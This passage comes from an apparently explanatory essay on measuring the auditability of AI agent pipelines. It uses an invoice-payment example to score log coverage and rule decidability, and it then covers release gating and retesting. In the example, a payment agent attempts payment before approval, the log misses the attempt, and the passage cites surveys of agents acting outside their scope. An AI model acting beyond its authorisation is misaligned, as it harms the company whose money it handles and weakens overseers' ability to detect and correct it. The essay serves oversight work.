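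| 10. Payment agent pays | payment | 4 | input | no |

Nine of the ten actions have an entry, so action coverage is 0.9. Those nine need 45 fields and the record has 36, so fidelity is 0.8. (Dividing the totals works here only because every action needs the same number of fields.)

Four of the five phases are visible, which gives a lifecycle coverage of 0.8. The blocked payment is missing because the gateway logs only the calls it allows. That phase has two steps, the agent's call and the gateway's refusal, so the gap size is 2.

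Attribution completeness is 0.6 because the matching agent drops the trace identifier, so nothing after that point can be traced back to the clerk. The integrity level is 2 because the log has a hash chain but no signatures.

The tester then checks five rules against the record and compares the verdicts with the true course of the run:

| Rule | Verdict from the record | What happened |
|---|---|---|
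| Matching comes before payment | kept | kept |
| Invoices above €10,000 go to the approver | kept | kept |
| The payment agent doesn't try to pay before approval | kept | broken |
| The approver's limit covers the amount | undecidable | kept |
| The selected supplier entry is current | undecidable | broken |

Three of the five rules get a verdict, for a score of 0.6. This score includes the third verdict even though it is wrong, so a tester should also report the share of rules that get a correct verdict, which is 0.4.

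### Why an average misleads

The five shares average a fairly high 0.74, even though the record can't show whether the agent used the supplier's current entry. High scores on other shares don't make up for that gap, because one missing field can make a rule undecidable however much else the log contains.

Ranking the repairs by how much they raise the average would also put them in the wrong order. Logging blocked calls in full would raise it to 0.80, but logging the selected entry with its status would raise it only to 0.78, because that fills only one of 45 fields. Yet the blocked call did no harm, while €12,400 went to the wrong account because of the outdated entry. Logging the selection should therefore come first. Blocked calls come second, because leaving them out makes it look as if a broken rule was followed. The approver's name and the trace identifier come third.

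| Measure | First run | Selection logged | Blocked calls logged too | Approver and trace identifier logged too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action coverage | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| Record fidelity | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Lifecycle coverage | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 | 1 |
| Gap size, in steps | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Decidable rules | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Correct verdicts | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Attribution completeness | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 |

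*Agent-Safety Evaluations as Load-Bearing Evidence* (Solozobov, 2026) uses the minimum of a similar set of measures as its headline score, since a claim is only as well supported as its weakest required property. The minimum is safer for a release decision, but it doesn't help with the order of repairs, because the lowest of the five shares here stays at 0.6 until the last repair. Solozobov's released software doesn't yet use the minimum. It scores twelve fields with something close to an average, and in a synthetic example it blocks a record at 0.542 and passes one at 0.667.

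Fidelity can fall when the record improves. If the gateway logged the blocked call with only one of its five fields, fidelity would drop from 0.82 to 0.76.

The last column still isn't good enough for release. Every rule is decidable, but the record lacks the lookup's result and the input to the selection. An auditor could see that the agent used an outdated entry, but not whether it had ignored the current one or never received it. Only the blind drill would expose this gap, because a fidelity of 0.86 doesn't show which fields are missing.

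### What only a simulation can measure

The tester can calculate these scores because they know ten relevant actions took place. An auditor of a live run sees only nine entries and, without other evidence, would calculate coverage as 9/9. Lifecycle coverage, gap size and attribution completeness have the same problem. Fidelity, decidable rules and the integrity level don't depend on unseen actions in this way, but the auditor can't tell from the record alone whether the verdicts are right.

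In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, Zhao (2026) proposes a partial substitute for live use, which is to compare the log, in both directions, with a record that the agent doesn't write and that every relevant action must reach. If the bank statement shows 500 transfers and 497 of them have an entry in the log, coverage of completed transfers is 0.994. The comparison can't show whether the log captures blocked attempts, because they never reach the bank.

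Zhao also sets a stricter standard for claims about many actions, such as "a person approves every payment above €10,000". Before anyone reads the records, the company has to fix the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records and who writes them, and the rule for deciding. One confirmed exception then contradicts the claim, even if other records are missing. To support the claim, the company must show that the records captured every such payment and that each one complied. Otherwise the claim is undecidable. By this standard, the verdict on early payment attempts, which was wrong, would have been "undecidable", because nothing showed that the log contained every attempt.

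The approval also has to match the payment. In Zhao's constructed example, an agent emails a document after a user confirms in the chat window, but the confirmation doesn't count because the server that issues permissions has no approval for that recipient and attachment. For the invoice, the approval should come from the finance system and name the same invoice, amount and account.

### The Auditability Card

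Nian and colleagues also propose a one-page disclosure called the Auditability Card. Five of its questions correspond to the five parts of an audit, and the sixth asks what happens if the logs are lost. After the three repairs, the pipeline's card could read:

| Question | Answer | Known gap |
|---|---|---|
| Which actions does the system record? | all ten relevant actions, including blocked calls | result of the lookup, input to the selection, approval screen, text and versions of the note |
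| Which phases does the record cover? | intake, checks, blocked payments, approval, payment | changes that people make to the supplier register |
| Which rules can a computer check? | the five tested rules | whether the approver read the screen carefully |
| What responsibility chain is available? | from each action back to the clerk, with the approver for payments | work inside the bank |
| What protects the record? | hash chain, level 2 | an administrator could rebuild the chain |
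| What happens if logs are missing? | the bank statement shows the amount, time and account, and the register has its own log of lookups | no other source shows the selection or the approval screen |

A company has to state its gaps on the card, but the card has no place for test results. Adding the scores, the number of runs, the date and the pipeline version would let readers see what evidence the answers are based on and whether the answers are out of date.

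### From scores to a release decision

Under Nian and colleagues' definition, a run is auditable if every measure meets a threshold that the company sets. For a release decision, it seems better to start from the individual gaps. A gap should block release if it prevents anyone from determining whether a rule that protects money was followed, leads to a wrong verdict, or makes faults caused by different parties look the same. It should also block release if nobody can repair it later, as with missing signatures.

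| Remaining gap | Decision | Owner and condition |
|---|---|---|
| Result of the lookup, input to the selection | blocks release | engineering lead logs both and repeats the drill |
| Approval screen | blocks release | finance manager has the system store a copy |
| No signatures or outside timestamps | blocks release | security manager switches both on before the first real payment |
| Text of the note, versions that the matching and payment agents read | accepted for six weeks | treasurer, with a clerk comparing every account with the register before payment |
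| Result of the selection | accepted | finance manager, because the logged choice already shows it |

An accepted gap needs an owner who can get it fixed, and usually an end date. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes developers responsible for building the logging and deployers responsible for configuring and protecting it. Whoever operates the orchestration layer has to keep the trail coherent across agents. A company that buys its agents from a vendor may therefore own a gap it can't fix without the vendor.

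*Toward Continuous Assurance for the Democratization of AI Agent Creation in Industry* (2026) describes a prototype that reports when the evidence for a decision is unavailable, instead of forcing a pass or fail. The prototype's decisions matched the expected ones in all six scenarios, which is encouraging but a very small test.

The first release should have limited permissions. *AI tests the limits of enterprise security governance* (Markovic, 2026) reports similar advice based on interviews with 154 executives: begin with human approval, widen the agent's autonomy once it has proved reliable, and keep the limits outside the agent. The pipeline could start with invoices under €500 from suppliers that have a single register entry, with a person approving each invoice.

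Reid and colleagues say companies often narrow an agent's scope like this because risk assessors won't authorise behaviour they can't characterise, so many agents never get beyond the experimental stage. One alternative they discuss is to treat the agent like an apprentice and collect evidence over time, although nobody can hold an agent accountable as they would an apprentice.

The evidence must come from the kind of work the company wants to allow next. Even a complete record of 300 small payments shows almost nothing about a €12,400 invoice from a supplier with two entries. Before raising the limit, the company should repeat the simulated runs and then allow a few such invoices under close supervision.

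The approvers also need testing. Reid and colleagues suggest putting known errors into the approval queue and comparing the share approvers catch under a normal workload with the share they catch when they have enough time. If approvers notice an old register date in 9 of 10 cases when they have enough time but in 3 of 10 under a normal workload, the company needs more approvers or fewer requests.

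### Checks and retests after release

A record that was complete in testing can stop arriving after a software update. Each day, the company can compare the bank statement with the payment entries and send itself a one-cent invoice to check that every expected entry appears.

Somebody should also withhold an entry to see whether the alarm goes off. Vendors' claims are weak evidence that it will. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026), a review of academic and industry sources, found that most sources on monitoring generative AI claim production use without an evaluation.

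The company should repeat the tests after any change to the model, prompts or tools. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends automatically running a fixed set of important cases and past failures after such changes, and after major changes to the documents the system retrieves. The company won't always choose when changes happen. *AI Assurance* (2026) reports that providers retire model versions within 12 to 18 months, and advises treating a move to a new model as a release in its own right.

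*Recursive Governance* (2026) goes further and would suspend an agent when its model version changes, until the agent passes validation again. It allows no exceptions for agents in the two highest risk tiers. This rule seems right for an agent that pays suppliers, provided clerks can take over while it is suspended.

Tests should also run on a schedule, because behaviour can change without an announcement. In a small manual trial, *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) found that a database function written with Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next.

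The company then has to compare the old and new versions. *RADE* (2026) uses the share of requests on which the type of outcome changes:

*D* = Pr[*gₜ*(*x*) ≠ *gₜ₊₁*(*x*)]

Here *gₜ*(*x*) is what version *t* does with request *x*, such as pay, hold or escalate. Suppose the new version changes the outcome type for six of 200 stored invoices, so *D* is 0.03. On four others, both versions pay, but the new one pays an old account. *D* doesn't include these four, because the outcome type is the same. The paper acknowledges this limit and recommends scoring correctness separately.

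*AgentDevel* (2026) instead bases the release decision on cases that change from pass to fail or from fail to pass between versions. If two versions each fail ten invoices, their totals match, but the new one may fail four that the old one handled correctly. Because agents vary between runs, the tester should repeat a case several times before counting it as a change.

The scores for the record need recalculating too, because a new model may pay every test invoice correctly while its provider returns fewer details for the log.

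### What organisations do

Few organisations seem to work this way yet. *AlphaEval* (2026) surveyed 27 companies that sell AI products and found that 63% had little confidence that model updates improved their products, about a quarter had no explicit evaluation criteria, and 70% relied on developers to do the testing as a side task. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), a field study based on a survey of 306 practitioners and 20 interviews, found that teams achieve reliability through the design of the whole system rather than better algorithms. This fits an approach built on limited permissions and outside checks.

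Many companies release agents before their controls are ready. *New Monte Carlo Research* (Sekuj, 2026) reports that two-thirds of organisations do so, based on a vendor's survey of 260 builders. *Your employees are already using AI tools you never approved* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes a OneTrust survey in which 47% encouraged the use of agents with controls in place and another 40% did so while still developing the controls. Only 5% said coordination and accountability were defined across a system's whole life. In a survey of 3,600 decision-makers reported in *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (Pogorelec, 2026), over half said their AI could act without routine review.

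IT Brief UK, a trade site, describes a survey in which 65.1% of respondents said that AI-enabled decisions must be explainable and traceable, but only 39% kept either an audit trail of inputs and outputs or a way to trace decisions back. The available software may partly explain this gap. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* found that open-source tools are most mature at capturing logs and that fewer tools organise them for analysis.

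Global Security Mag's *New Cequence & EMA Research* summarises a survey sponsored by the security company Cequence, in which 65% of organisations had seen an agent act outside its intended scope. 29% had a measurable business impact as a result, and 36% caught the problem before it did damage. Only 34% checked an agent's authorisation at each action. About 4% first learned of trouble from a customer or partner, as would happen if the supplier complained about the missing €12,400.

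Companies may be becoming more cautious. Plumb (2026), in *Share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes falls*, reports that 56% of organisations with autonomous agents allowed some production changes based on automated tests alone, or planned to within a year, down from 75% a month earlier. Such a large drop in one month could partly reflect a difference in who answered.

Vendors selling products paid for several of these surveys, and the surveys asked people about their controls without inspecting the logs. People's confidence in their controls is weak evidence that the controls work. IDM's *One in Five Firms Blind to Unsanctioned AI Agents* describes an AvePoint survey of 750 leaders in which 72% of those "very confident" that they could prevent unauthorised data access through AI had experienced such an incident in the past year.

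### Objections to the scores

Nobody has established what score is good enough. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that they give no empirical guidance on thresholds. An action coverage threshold of 0.9 would have passed the first invoice run, but also a run whose only missing entry was the final payment. A company can partly avoid this problem by listing the actions that must always appear and requiring full coverage of those. The other scores then mainly show whether the record is getting better or worse. The company still has to judge which losses matter when it writes the list.

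The measures also cover only rules that a computer can check. A rule such as "Question any invoice that looks unusual" may prevent more losses than all five tested rules, but it isn't scored. People have to check such rules by reviewing a sample of runs, and even then they can't tell from the record what an approver understood.

Much of the supporting evidence comes from the researchers' own tools: the Agent Audit scan, the Aegis gateway and implicit execution tracing. Zhao's later work on claims comes from the same group, and its main example uses constructed records. Solozobov, working independently, found that four existing inputs scored between 0.458 and 0.833 for the evidence they held, and that none of the scored traces met the conditions for a replay. These findings support the general concern about incomplete records but don't validate the measures, because Solozobov scored different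 properties.

A high score can also mean little, because the company chooses what to count. By convention, a company with no written rules gets a perfect 1 for decidable rules. If the invoice team dropped "input" from its list of required fields, fidelity in the first run would rise from 0.80 to 0.86, the same gain as from the three real repairs, without any change to the log.

Someone outside the project should therefore set the rules, relevant actions and required fields before the first scored run, and approve any later change to them. The company should also keep running blind drills with new faults. Reid and colleagues suggest a similar exercise for live systems, in which reviewers reconstruct a sample of finished runs and the company measures how accurately and quickly they do it. If the scores are high but reviewers can't explain how a supplier's account number reached the payment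 agent, the company should trust the reviewers' result over the scores and stop widening the agents' permissions.
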